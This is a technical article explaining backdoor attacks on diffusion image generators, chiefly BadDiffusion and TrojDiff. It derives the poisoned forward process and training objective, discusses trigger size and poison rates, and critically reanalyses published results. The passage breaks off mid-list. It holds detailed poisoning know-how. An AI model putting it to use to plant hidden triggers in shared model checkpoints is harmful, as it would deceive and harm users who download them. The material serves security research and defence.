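# Backdoors implanted in the noise and sampling process of diffusion models

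## How diffusion models turn noise into images, and what a backdoor changes

A diffusion model makes images, sound or other data by starting from random noise and removing that noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion and most other well-known image generators of the early 2020s work this way. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. The model works normally on ordinary input, but when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker (the trigger), it produces an output the attacker also chose (the target). Security researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where the trigger might be a small sticker on a road sign. In December 2022 they turned to backdoors in diffusion models, with the trigger placed in the initial noise, the random array from which generation starts. The arithmetic that turns noise into an image determines whether such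 an attack works and under what conditions it fails.

### From image to noise

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) sets out the design, usually called DDPM, that the first backdoor papers attacked. Its forward process turns a training image into noise and involves no learning. A neural network learns the reverse process, which turns noise back into an image.

The forward process takes an image x_0 and mixes in a little Gaussian noise, T times over. Step t shrinks the current array by a factor √(1−β_t) and adds noise of variance β_t, where β_1 to β_T are small numbers that the designer fixes in advance. Ho and colleagues took T = 1000 and let β_t rise in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Nobody has to run these steps one at a time, because a sum of Gaussian steps is itself Gaussian. Write ᾱ_t for the product of all the factors (1−β_s) up to step t. The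 noisy image at any step is then

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

where ε holds one independent standard normal draw for each pixel value.

A single pixel is enough to see what this does. DDPM scales pixel values to run from −1 to 1. Take x_0 = 0.6 and suppose the draw is ε = 0.5. Under the schedule above, ᾱ_500 is about 0.0786, so halfway through the process the image has weight 0.280 and the noise has weight 0.960:

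x_500 = 0.280 × 0.6 + 0.960 × 0.5 = 0.648

By step 1000, the weight on the image has dropped to 0.0064, so the array x_T is almost entirely noise. Generation can therefore start from fresh random noise instead of a noised image.

### What the network learns, and one step back

The noise-prediction network, written ε_θ(x_t, t), receives a noisy image and the step number and estimates the noise in it. (θ stands for the network's weights.) Training draws an image, a random step and some random noise, builds x_t with the formula above, and penalises the squared error of the estimate:

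L = E‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε, t)‖²

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likens the network to a "noise detective". Ho and colleagues arrived at this loss by starting from a bound on the likelihood of the data and dropping the weight that the bound attaches to each step. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs, the simpler loss brought the Fréchet inception distance down from 13.51 to 3.17. (The distance, FID for short, measures how far generated images are from real ones; lower is better.)

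An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the image, since the forward formula can be solved for x_0:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

If the network predicts noise of 0.5 for the example pixel, the formula returns exactly 0.6. If it predicts 0.6, the pixel estimate falls to about 0.26. The error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.34 in the image because the formula divides by √ᾱ_t, which is small this early in generation. A backdoor uses this sensitivity to steer the image by pushing the network's noise estimates consistently in one direction.

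To generate, the DDPM sampler draws x_T from a standard normal distribution and then repeats one rule from t = T down to t = 1:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t)·(x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t·z

Here α_t is 1−β_t, and z is fresh random noise, which the sampler leaves out at the last step. For the example pixel at step 500, β_t is about 0.0100. The part in brackets is 0.648 − 0.0105 × 0.5 = 0.643, and dividing by √α_t gives 0.646. Ho and colleagues tried two settings for the size of the fresh noise and got similar results. The simpler one sets σ_t² = β_t, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.100 here. If z is −1, the pixel becomes 0.546.

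In this step, the learned part moved the pixel by 0.002 and the random part moved it by fifty times as much. The network's small corrections still shape the final image because they add up in a consistent direction over hundreds of steps, while the random changes partly cancel.

Much of the later literature uses scores instead of noise. The score function is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images, ∇ log p_t(x), and gives the direction in which that density increases fastest at each point. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) built a general theory of diffusion models on it. For one known image and one draw of noise, the score is −ε/√(1−ᾱ_t) in the DDPM notation used in *Score-based Denoising Diffusion with Non-Isotropic Gaussian Noise Models* (2022). For the example pixel, this is −0.52, which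 points from 0.648 back down toward the shrunken clean value of 0.168. Averaging over all the images that could have led to the same x_t gives the score of the noisy data. A well-trained network's output is this score times −√(1−ᾱ_t), so predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the score.

### The sampler is a separate choice

The training loss contains x_0, x_t and ε. It contains nothing about how to travel from x_t to x_{t−1}. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, noticed that this leaves the rule for taking steps, the sampler, open to change after training is over. The survey by Truong, Dang and Le (2024), *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, lists a single loss for DDPM and for the newer method, DDIM, next to two different sampling rules. The DDIM rule first predicts the clean image and then adds back the amount of noise that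 suits the next step:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1}·x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}−σ_t²)·ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t·z

The DDIM paper writes α_t for DDPM's ᾱ_t, which often causes confusion. The parameter η scales σ_t. Setting η = 1 gives the DDPM sampler, while η = 0 removes the fresh noise added at each step, so the initial noise alone determines the image.

Without fresh noise, the sampler can also skip steps. The example pixel can go from step 500 to step 250, where the weights are 0.724 and 0.690, and land on 0.724 × 0.6 + 0.690 × 0.5 = 0.779. The forward process would produce the same value at step 250 from the same ε. A real network's estimate changes from step to step, so skipping steps loses some accuracy, but far less than it does with the random sampler. The table gives FID for one CIFAR-10 network that Song and colleagues trained and then sampled in different ways.

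| Sampler | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, η = 0 | 13.36 | 4.67 | 4.16 | 4.04 |
| η = 0.5 | 16.66 | 5.25 | 4.46 | 4.29 |
| DDPM, η = 1 | 41.07 | 8.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| DDPM, larger noise variance | 367.43 | 32.72 | 9.99 | 3.17 |

The weights are the same in every cell, and the score runs from 3.17 to 367.

The two kinds of sampler also differ in how far the initial noise determines the image. DDPM adds randomness at each step, so one x_T can lead to a wide variety of images. DDIM at η = 0 adds no randomness, so one x_T leads to one image, and changing the number of steps mostly preserves its main features.

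There is a cleaner way to see the relation. Let the steps become infinitely small, and the DDPM reverse process turns into a stochastic differential equation (SDE), an equation with a random term. Song and colleagues, in their work on score-based models, showed that each such equation has a companion with no random term, an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which produces the same distribution of noisy images at every time. With the network's estimate in place of the score, the pair reads

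SDE: dx = [f(t)·x + (g(t)²/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε_θ(x, t)] dt + g(t) dw̄

ODE: dx = [f(t)·x + (g(t)²/(2√(1−ᾱ_t)))·ε_θ(x, t)] dt

where f(t) sets the shrinking, g(t) sets the amount of noise and w̄ is a random walk running backward in time. The ODE gives the network's estimate half the weight that the SDE gives it. For a clean model with accurate scores this makes no difference to the images as a population. For a backdoored one it can, and an attack fitted to one sampler can fail under another.

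*DPM-Solver* (2022) starts from the ODE. Randomness limits the step size at which an SDE solver still converges. The ODE has no randomness, so its solver can take larger steps. The method computes the shrinking term exactly and approximates only the part that involves the network. On CIFAR-10 it reached an FID of 4.70 with 10 network evaluations and 2.87 with 20. Its simplest version is algebraically equivalent to the DDIM step at η = 0.

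Users have a strong reason to prefer these faster samplers. The DDIM paper reports that generating 50,000 CIFAR-sized images with the DDPM sampler took about 20 hours on a single 2080 Ti graphics card. An attacker who publishes a model therefore cannot count on users running it for a thousand steps with the sampler the attacker planned for.

### What a backdoor has to achieve

A backdoored generator must produce images as good and as varied as a clean model's when it starts from ordinary noise, and it must produce the target when the noise contains the trigger. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) named these goals attack stealth and target fidelity. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022), which introduced the BadDiffusion attack, calls them utility and specificity.

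A network can detect a trigger in random noise because, across many pixels, the trigger's shift adds up faster than the noise does. A shift of 0.5 in one pixel is too small to detect against noise with a standard deviation of 1. But adding 0.5 to each of 400 pixel values moves their sum by 200, which is ten times the sum's standard deviation of 20.

Rawat and colleagues proved that if the target lies outside the normal data, a backdoor can be perfectly stealthy only if ordinary sampling has zero probability of producing a trigger input. Shifted Gaussian noise doesn't strictly meet this condition, because the ordinary distribution could in principle produce any array that the shifted one can. With a shift of this size, though, a user could generate images for a lifetime without producing the trigger by accident.

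The usual threat model (the assumptions about who can do what) comes from Chou and colleagues. A user downloads a diffusion model checkpoint, which is a file of trained weights, from a third party. The attacker made that checkpoint, either by training from scratch or by fine-tuning someone else's clean model, and had full control over the training data, the loss function and the other training settings. Before relying on the model, the user generates images from ordinary noise, looks at them, and computes FID and perhaps the Inception score, an older measure of quality and variety. The user accepts the model if the scores match what the attacker advertised. For the attack to succeed, clean images must be as good as advertised, and triggered outputs must fall within some small distance of the target.

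The setting is plausible because model weights are shared freely. Truong and colleagues point to platforms such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a modified model, and *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors to poisoned datasets and third-party models. The user's check covers only one of the attacker's two goals, because it uses ordinary noise, on which a successful backdoor does nothing. This threat model leaves open the harder question of how the trigger gets into noise that the user's own software draws.

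### Why the classifier recipe does not carry over

Backdooring a classifier is simple. As Chen, Song and Li (2023) describe in *TrojDiff*, the attacker stamps a trigger on a few training images and changes their labels to the target class. The network then learns to associate the trigger with that class through ordinary training.

The recipe relies on training examples that pair an input with an output. In a diffusion model, the attacker cares about the pair formed by an initial noise array and the finished image it produces, but the training loss doesn't use such pairs. The network receives a partly noised image and predicts the noise, so there is no label to change. Training also samples ε anew each time, independently of the image, so no particular starting noise is tied to any particular image.

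If an attacker stamps a white square on some of the training photographs, the model learns to generate a photograph with a white square now and then. Nothing ties the square to the initial noise, because by step 1000 its weight is only 0.0064, too faint to act as a signal. To put a trigger into x_T, the attacker has to change the forward process so that noised copies of the target drift toward the trigger, and then adjust the noise that the network must predict accordingly. BadDiffusion was the first attack to do so.

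Older generators were easier to backdoor. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a noise vector into an image in one pass, and it is trained to fool a second network, the discriminator, which tells real images from fakes. Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, could therefore train the backdoor directly. They set one value of the noise vector to −100, which ordinary sampling would never produce, and used a second discriminator to judge the triggered outputs against the target images. Clean FID got 0.8% worse on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and slightly better on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of faces. They also backdoored autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, using a coloured square in the picture as the trigger. Rawat and colleagues objected that BAAAN changes training too heavily to corrupt an existing model, and showed that an attacker could tamper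 with a finished one, even one as large as the face generator StyleGAN. Together the two papers suggested that a generator's input noise could carry a trigger with almost no loss of clean quality. Neither had a method for a generator that needs hundreds of passes to make one image, so Chou and colleagues set the GAN work aside.

### How researchers keep score

Fréchet inception distance compares two sets of images, real and generated. An image-recognition network (Inception) converts each image into a list of features. The features of each set have a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and the distance between the real set r and the generated set g is

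FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r·Σ_g)^{1/2})

Researchers mainly measure clean quality by computing the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on untriggered outputs. FID summarizes a whole set of images, so leaking the target once in several thousand ordinary images would hardly change it. It also depends on the reference set. The same DDPM model scored 3.17 against CIFAR-10's training images and 5.24 against its test images. The sampler and the number of steps affect FID even more, so comparing a clean model with a backdoored one is meaningful only when everything else is equal.

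When the target is one fixed image, the natural measure is mean squared error (MSE), the squared difference between output and target averaged over all pixel values. MSE is meaningless when the target is a whole class of images. It also depends on the pixel scale, so rescaling pixels from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1 divides it by four. Failures can also be hard to see in an average. If 98 of 100 triggered outputs match the target perfectly and the other two each have an MSE of 0.25, the mean is 0.005, about the same as if every pixel in all 100 outputs were off by 0.07.

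The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to come closer to what a viewer would notice. It slides a small window over both images and compares brightness, contrast and pattern inside it:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μ_x·μ_y + c_1)(2σ_xy + c_2) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c_1)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c_2))

The μ and σ terms are the means, variances and covariance within the window, and c_1 and c_2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Like MSE, SSIM needs a single reference image, and it can give a low score to a copy of the target that is only shifted by a few pixels.

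Attack success rate is the share of triggered outputs that count as hits, and the criterion for a hit depends on the target. With a single target image, a hit is usually an output whose MSE from that image falls below a threshold. With a target class, a hit is an output that a separate classifier assigns to that class, and the classifier may label a smeared or repetitive picture as a horse. A 95% rate under one criterion doesn't predict the rate under another. Some papers therefore also report precision, the share of generated images that look like plausible members of the real set, and recall, the share of the real set's variety that the generated images cover.

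Poison rate is the fraction of training examples that teach the backdoor. The measure comes from research on classifiers, where the attacker often controls only a small part of someone else's dataset, so an attack that works at a low rate is easier to carry out. Under the threat model above, the attacker runs the whole training process and can poison any fraction of the data. A low rate still helps because it leaves more clean examples to maintain image quality. But the attacker can also repeat poisoned examples, weight them more heavily in the loss or train for longer, so two models with the same poison rate may have been trained on the trigger to very different degrees.

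## December 2022: BadDiffusion shifts the noise toward a trigger

BadDiffusion, an attack that Chou and colleagues published in December 2022, changes the forward process for some of the training examples. The same network then learns two reverse processes, one for ordinary noise and one for noise that contains the trigger.

### A forward process with a different end point

Let y be the target image and g the trigger, for example a small grey square. The attacker takes a training photograph x and pastes the trigger onto it:

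r = M⊙g + (1−M)⊙x

The mask M is 1 under the trigger and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. So r is simply the photograph with a patch covering part of it. The poisoned forward process is

x'_t = √ᾱ_t·y + (1−√ᾱ_t)·r + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

The first and last terms are the ordinary DDPM formula applied to the target. The middle term is new. As the target fades out, the stamped photograph fades in, and its weight is exactly what the target has lost. Written as a single step, the process is

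x'_t = √α_t·x'_{t−1} + (1−√α_t)·r + √β_t·ε

so each step pulls the array a little way toward r while adding the usual amount of noise. By step 1000 the target has a weight of 0.006 and the stamped photograph has 0.994. The array is then standard Gaussian noise centred on r, where the ordinary process would have left it centred on zero.

### What the network has to predict

Changing the forward process is only half of the job. The user's sampler knows nothing about r, so the network's output has to do all the work of steering the array back to y. The right output is easy to find if one subtracts r from every state. Call the result u_t:

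u_t = x'_t − r = √ᾱ_t·(y−r) + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

This is an ordinary diffusion with no trigger term in it. It starts from the "image" y−r and ends in noise centred on zero, so the ordinary DDPM step reverses it. With the true noise ε in place of the network's estimate, that step is

u_{t−1} = (1/√α_t)·(u_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε) + σ_t·z

Putting r back on both sides gives

x'_{t−1} = (1/√α_t)·(x'_t − (1−√α_t)·r − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε) + σ_t·z

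Compared with the normal sampler, there is one extra term, (1−√α_t)·r. The sampler has no place for it. It subtracts the network's output, multiplied by β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t), and nothing else. The attacker therefore hides the extra term inside that output. Dividing it by β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t), and using β_t = 1−α_t = (1−√α_t)(1+√α_t), cancels the factor 1−√α_t and leaves the training goal for poisoned examples:

ε + [√(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t)]·r

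The second part is the correction term. In the standard schedule, α_t stays between 0.98 and 0.9999, so the denominator is always close to 2 and the correction is about half of √(1−ᾱ_t) times r.

Chou and colleagues use a longer derivation, working out the posterior of the backdoored process and matching its mean to the network's. Their equation 9 gives the goal as (ρ_t·δ_t/(1−α_t))·r + ε, with ρ_t = 1−√α_t and δ_t = √(1−ᾱ_t). Factoring 1−α_t as above turns this into the same expression. The formula for x'_t used here comes from their equation 6, where the coefficient of r is 1−√ᾱ_t. The line under their equation 8 gives it as √(1−ᾱ_t), but the loss follows only from the version in equation 6.

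The table shows how the weights change under the standard 1000-step schedule.

| Step t | Weight of target y | Weight of stamped photograph r | Weight of noise ε | Multiple of r in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.947 | 0.053 | 0.321 | 0.161 |
| 250 | 0.724 | 0.276 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| 500 | 0.280 | 0.720 | 0.960 | 0.481 |
| 1000 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.503 |

Generation starts at the bottom row of the table and moves up. The network must output the largest correction at the start, when the input is almost entirely noise and trigger, and almost none at the end, when the target has replaced the trigger. The factor of about one half comes from the DDPM step rule, and the same models mostly fail to produce the target when sampled with DDIM or DPM-Solver.

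### One pixel

Suppose the target pixel is 0.6 and the trigger is black at that position, so r = −1. Take ᾱ_t = 0.36 and α_t = 0.98, which keep the arithmetic simple. (In the standard schedule ᾱ_t reaches 0.36 near step 315, where α_t is about 0.994. The goal comes out the same to two decimals.) Then

x'_t = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.8ε = −0.04 + 0.8ε

and the network's goal is ε − 0.8/1.99, or about ε − 0.40. On a clean example it would be ε alone.

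If ε is 0.5, the noisy pixel is 0.36 and the goal is 0.098. Without its random part, the DDPM step gives (0.36 − 0.025 × 0.098)/0.990 = 0.361. If the network had predicted the true noise of 0.5, the step would have given 0.351. The false prediction therefore shifts the pixel by 0.010, away from the black trigger and toward the target.

Part of that push offsets the division by √α_t, which enlarges the trigger along with everything else in the array. With the correction, the trigger's weight falls from 0.400 to 0.394 in this step, matching its weight in the poisoned forward process one step earlier, instead of growing to 0.404. The fresh noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14 here and hides a change this small in any single step, but the correction points the same way every time.

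### Two kinds of example, one network

Before training, the attacker sets aside a fraction of the dataset as poisoned. Each training example then gets a random step t and a fresh draw of noise, as usual. If the example is clean, the network sees the noised photograph and the loss is the ordinary DDPM one. If it is poisoned, the photograph only supplies the background of r. The attacker's code mixes the target, the stamped photograph and the noise into x'_t and uses the shifted goal:

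‖ε + [√(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t)]·r − ε_θ(x'_t, t)‖²

Examples aren't labelled as clean or poisoned, so the network has to infer which they are from the noisy array and the step number. When these leave the answer uncertain, training on squared error pushes the network's output toward an average of the two goals, weighted by how likely each one is. With 5% poison, the odds before taking the array into account are 19 to 1 against the trigger.

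A visible patch far outweighs those odds. On a 32×32 colour image, a 14×14 patch covers 588 pixel values. If the trigger shifts each of them by 0.5, a typical triggered starting array is about e^73 times likelier under triggered noise than under ordinary noise. An ideal network could easily tell the two kinds of noise apart at a poison rate of 5% or far lower, so the attack's limits at low poison rates must come from how well a real network learns from a small number of examples.

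The noise is centred differently in training and at generation, which is easy to miss in the formulas. In training, it ends up centred on r, a whole photograph with a patch on it. At generation, the attacker draws x_T from noise centred on g alone, which is zero outside the patch. The photograph changes between training examples but the patch does not, so the patch is the only reliable cue. This is presumably why the network also responds to it against a blank background. *BadDiffusion*, the slides for Chou, Chen and Ho's 2023 conference talk, shows the target appearing whether or not the triggered input contains a face. The same property lets the attack work on inpainting, where the input is a damaged picture.

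BadDiffusion does not change the DDPM sampler. The same weights and update rule produce both clean and backdoored images, and only the mean of the initial noise differs.

Some of the learned response is visible in the network's activations. In *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark that reruns nine attacks on diffusion models, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the activations of the units in the first three convolutional layers of a BadDiffusion model over 1000 steps, with and without the trigger. Some units were much more active on triggered noise at the start of generation, and the gap shrank as generation went on. This fits the table above, where the correction is largest at step 1000 and then fades, although Lin and colleagues suggest only that a small group of units may carry the backdoor.

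### How accurately the models hit the target

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of a Google-released DDPM for 50 epochs. They tried two triggers, a grey square (Grey Box) and a small road sign (Stop Sign), both 14×14 pixels. Each trigger had five targets: a shoe, a hat, a corner pattern (Corner), the trigger's own pattern in its original place (NoShift), and the same pattern moved up and to the left (Shift). For every model, they generated 10,000 images from triggered noise and averaged the MSE from the target. They repeated the fine-tuning three times.

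| Poison rate | MSE, Grey Box to Hat | SSIM, Grey Box to Hat | MSE, range over all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no attack) | 0.241 | 0.00005 | 0.106 to 0.338 |
| 5% | 0.158 | 0.312 | 0.051 to 0.166 |
| 10% | 0.0070 | 0.967 | 0.0026 to 0.0095 |
| 20% | 0.000012 | 1.000 | 0.000012 to 0.00071 |
| 30% | 0.0000057 | 1.000 | 0.0000055 to 0.000092 |

At 20%, the match for the hat is almost exact. An MSE of 0.000012 corresponds to a typical error of 0.0035 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is smaller than one step of an 8-bit image. All of these figures come from sampling without clipping the pixel values at each step. Clipping is optional and disrupts the attack.

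The drop between 5% and 20% suggests that each triggered start either reaches the target or misses it altogether, and that the poison rate changes how often it misses. If the model were just drawing the hat a little more sharply each time, the drop would be much less steep. If a miss scores the no-attack MSE of 0.241 and a hit scores nearly zero, an average of 0.158 means that about 66% of the starts miss and 34% hit. SSIM should then be about 0.34, and the measured value is 0.312. At 10% poison, the same calculation gives 3% misses and an expected SSIM of 0.97, against a measured 0.967. The other nine pairs behave similarly. The close agreement between two separate measures supports this reading, but only the individual images could prove it.

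When the attack misses, the output is probably blank. The no-attack MSE for Hat, Shoe and Corner is the same to three digits under both triggers, which would be a strange coincidence if the clean model had been turning triggered noise into varied photographs. *TooBad* (2026) reports a similar failure in two of BadDiffusion's successors, which yield only black images with stray artefacts at very low poison rates. It excludes such images from its comparison with a newer attack because they can earn deceptively good MSE and SSIM scores.

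### Is 5% poison enough?

Chou and colleagues conclude that a "5% poison rate is sufficient to obtain an effective backdoored model" in most of their settings, but their results are hard to reconcile with that claim. At 5%, none of the ten trigger-target pairs has an MSE below 0.05, and the MSE is still 30% to 68% of that of a model with no backdoor. Grey Box to Shoe has the largest proportional reduction (from 0.338 to 0.102), and Stop Sign to Corner has the smallest (from 0.106 to 0.072).

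Some of the disagreement is over what "effective" means. The threat model requires an MSE below some threshold but doesn't specify its value. An attacker who runs the model personally and can discard failures might accept a trigger that works every second or third time. For an attacker who needs the target on demand, a 5% poison rate falls well short in these experiments and 10% comes close.

The 5% results also differ between experiments. In a separate experiment that tracked Grey Box to Hat every ten epochs, the model at 5% poison finished with an MSE of 0.074 after 50 epochs. The main results give 0.158 for what looks like the same configuration. At 20% poison, the two experiments nearly match (0.000011 and 0.000012).

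A 5% poison rate needs more training time. It worked almost perfectly when the attackers trained a model from scratch for 400 epochs, with an MSE of 0.0000032 for the hat and 0.000046 for the corner pattern. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so multiplying that number by the poison rate and the number of epochs gives how many times the network saw a poisoned example. The published Grey Box to Hat results follow a much more regular pattern when sorted by that count than when sorted by poison rate.

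| Poison rate | Epochs | Poisoned examples seen | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 100,000 | 0.084 |
| 5% | 50 | 125,000 | 0.158 (0.074 in the second experiment) |
| 20% | 20 | 200,000 | 0.0071 |
| 10% | 50 | 250,000 | 0.0070 |
| 50% | 10 | 250,000 | 0.00073 |
| 20% | 30 | 300,000 | 0.00064 |
| 20% | 40 | 400,000 | 0.000032 |
| 20% | 50 | 500,000 | 0.000011 |
| 5% | 400, from scratch | 1,000,000 | 0.0000032 |

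The number of poisoned examples isn't the only factor. Two models that each saw 250,000 of them differ tenfold in MSE, and the model in the last row was trained from random weights. If each sampling run either produces the target or misses it, the errors in the first two rows mean that the backdoor fails roughly a third to two thirds of the time. It becomes dependable at around 200,000 to 300,000 poisoned examples, whether the attacker reaches that number through a high poison rate or longer training.

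BadDiffusion states that 10 epochs are enough for the hat at 20% poison, but the table lists an MSE of 0.084 and an SSIM of 0.61 at that point. Ten epochs do suffice at 50%. The paper also recommends fine-tuning over training from scratch for its better FID at a comparable MSE. Both methods reach very small errors at 20% and 50% poison, but at 5% the MSE for the hat is roughly 50,000 times higher after fine-tuning than after training from scratch.

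Later work mostly gives a figure higher than 5%. The conference slides already put the requirement at 5 to 10%. *VillanDiffusion* (2023), by the same three researchers, describes about 10% as sufficient on CIFAR-10 for a more general version of the attack, with 100 epochs of fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues reran BadDiffusion with a grey box as the trigger and a cat as the target, and measured an MSE of 0.02 at 10% poison and 0.000026 at 30%. Their error at 10% is about twice the worst of the ten original pairs, but it falls sharply over the same range of poison rates. The run at 10% took them 67 minutes on a server with workstation graphics cards, so an attacker needs very little extra computing time to raise the poison rate or train for longer.

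Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also used BadDiffusion as a baseline in *UIBDiffusion*, a paper on faint, optimised triggers, and found an SSIM of 0.69 at 5% poison, 0.86 at 10% and 0.99 at 20%. Compared with the original results at the same poison rates, their 5% result is slightly better than any and their 10% result is worse than all, which again suggests that the outcome in this range depends on details of the run. At 5%, they measured a 56% success rate for VillanDiffusion. *TooBad* found that the same attack's success dropped sharply at 5% and vanished below it.

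### The size of the trigger

Chou and colleagues also resized both triggers, from 18×18 pixels down to 4×4. For Grey Box to Hat, the MSE was 0.013 with the largest box, about 0.16 with boxes of 14, 11 and 8 pixels, and 0.233 with the smallest, which was hardly better than no attack. The attack also worked better with larger boxes for the other targets.

A smaller patch gives the network less evidence of the trigger. A 4×4 patch covers 48 pixel values, compared with 588 for the standard size. With the same illustrative shift of 0.5 per value, the typical evidence for the trigger falls from a factor of e^73 to about 400, and it varies widely between draws. At 5% poison, where the starting odds are 19 to 1 against a trigger, a fair number of triggered arrays would be ambiguous even to an ideal network.

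The Stop Sign results are less stable across sizes than the paper says. For all five targets, the 4×4 sign gave the highest MSE of the five sizes, and for the hat the MSE rose from 0.082 at the standard size to 0.166. Between 18 and 8 pixels there is no clear trend, and for three of the targets the 8×8 sign worked better than any other. A colourful sign differs from a grey square in both contrast and pattern, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

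The results for 14×14 triggers in this test nearly match those at a 5% poison rate in the main experiment, so the resized triggers were probably tested at about that rate. If so, they were tested where the attack is least reliable and any extra signal helps most. These results don't show how much trigger size matters for a well-trained backdoor.

### Larger images

Chou and colleagues also fine-tuned a second Google model, trained on the CelebA-HQ faces at 256×256 pixels, for 100 epochs. The trigger was a pair of eyeglasses, which could plausibly appear in a portrait, and the target was a picture of a cat. The MSE fell from 0.385 with no attack to 0.0033 at 20% poison, 0.00026 at 30% and 0.000017 at 50%. They judge 20% to be enough, which holds for this pair but less well for the grey box trigger and hat target on the same faces. There the MSE was still 0.066 at 20%, about a quarter of the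 no-attack value, and reached 0.001 only at 30%. These results come from single runs, whereas the CIFAR-10 results are averages over three.

The face result has proved harder to reproduce than the CIFAR-10 one. With a glasses trigger, a cat target and 50% poison, Lin and colleagues still had an MSE of 0.26 after 50 epochs. They suggest that larger images may need more training, and *VillanDiffusion* did train for 1,500 epochs on the same dataset. But too little exposure to the trigger can't fully explain the result. Lin and colleagues' run used as many poisoned images as 25 full passes through the dataset, while the original attack reached 0.0033 with the equivalent of 20, using 20% poison for 100 epochs. Some other difference in the training must account for the gap, but neither paper identifies it.

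## March 2023: TrojDiff aims at whole classes of images and alters the sampler

BadDiffusion trains a model to reproduce one chosen picture. TrojDiff, which Chen and colleagues published in March 2023, can also make a model produce new images of a chosen class, such as a different horse each time. The network still learns to predict plain noise, and the sampler, rather than the network, corrects for the trigger. The attacker therefore needs a special sampler as well as a backdoored model.

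In December 2022, Chou and colleagues called BadDiffusion the first study of backdoor attacks on diffusion models. Three months later, Chen and colleagues presented TrojDiff as the first Trojan (backdoor) attack on them and did not cite BadDiffusion. Both papers appeared at CVPR 2023, and Truong and colleagues describe them as concurrent, but BadDiffusion was made public first. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, credits BadDiffusion as the first and treats TrojDiff as an extension to more kinds of target.

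### Blending the trigger into the noise

BadDiffusion adds its trigger on top of ordinary noise, while TrojDiff mixes the two in fixed proportions. If δ is the trigger image, with pixel values from −1 to 1, the triggered starting array is

x_T = (1−γ)·δ + γ·ε

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the share of noise. Chen and colleagues blended in a picture of Hello Kitty at γ = 0.6, which gives the picture a weight of 0.4. They write μ for the trigger's part, (1−γ)·δ.

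TrojDiff blends the trigger with the noise because DDPM scales its images to run from −1 to 1, and adding the trigger at full strength would push the input out of that range. The argument is loose, since about 32% of ordinary Gaussian noise values already lie outside the range. Blending does keep more values inside it, though. At a white pixel (δ = 1), 52% of values fall outside if the attacker adds the trigger at full strength, compared with 17% if the attacker blends it at γ = 0.6.

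The blend is also weaker than ordinary noise. Its root-mean-square value is between 0.60 and 0.72, depending on the trigger image, while that of ordinary noise on a 32×32 colour image stays within a few hundredths of 1. Measuring the initial noise before generation would immediately reveal the difference.

For a patch trigger, such as a white square in the bottom right corner, γ becomes a mask with its own value at each pixel, and δ becomes an all-white image. γ is 1 outside the patch, so the formula gives ordinary noise there. Chen and colleagues set γ to 0.1 inside the patch, so each value there is 0.9 + 0.1ε, which looks almost white.

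### How the trigger enters, step by step

The poisoned forward process starts from a target image x_0 and leads to the triggered noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·(γ·ε + μ)

This is the ordinary DDPM formula with the blend in place of ε. The trigger fades in with the noise, always in the same proportion to it. In BadDiffusion, the trigger instead replaces the target as the target fades. At step 100 of the standard schedule, the trigger's weight is 0.128 in TrojDiff with γ = 0.6 and 0.053 in BadDiffusion. At step 1000, the weights are 0.400 and 0.994, respectively.

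To produce this result one step at a time, each step has to add a little more of the trigger:

x_t = √α_t·x_{t−1} + k_t·μ + √(1−α_t)·γ·ε_t

The coefficients k_t must bring the accumulated trigger to √(1−ᾱ_t) after every step, even though each step also shrinks the trigger already present. Chen and colleagues solve for them in order. Before step 1 there is no trigger, so k_1 = √(1−ᾱ_1), which is 0.0100 in the standard schedule. At step 2 the total must reach 0.0148, and the earlier 0.0100 has barely shrunk, so k_2 is 0.0048. At step 3 the total must reach 0.0190, so k_3 is 0.0041, and so on up to step 1000.

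They write that they could not get an analytic solution for k_t, so they compute it numerically. One does exist. The trigger's weight before step t is √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) by construction, so

k_t = √(1−ᾱ_t) − √α_t·√(1−ᾱ_{t−1})

Nothing in the attack depends on this, but it makes the modified sampler much easier to read.

### Three kinds of target

Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of target:

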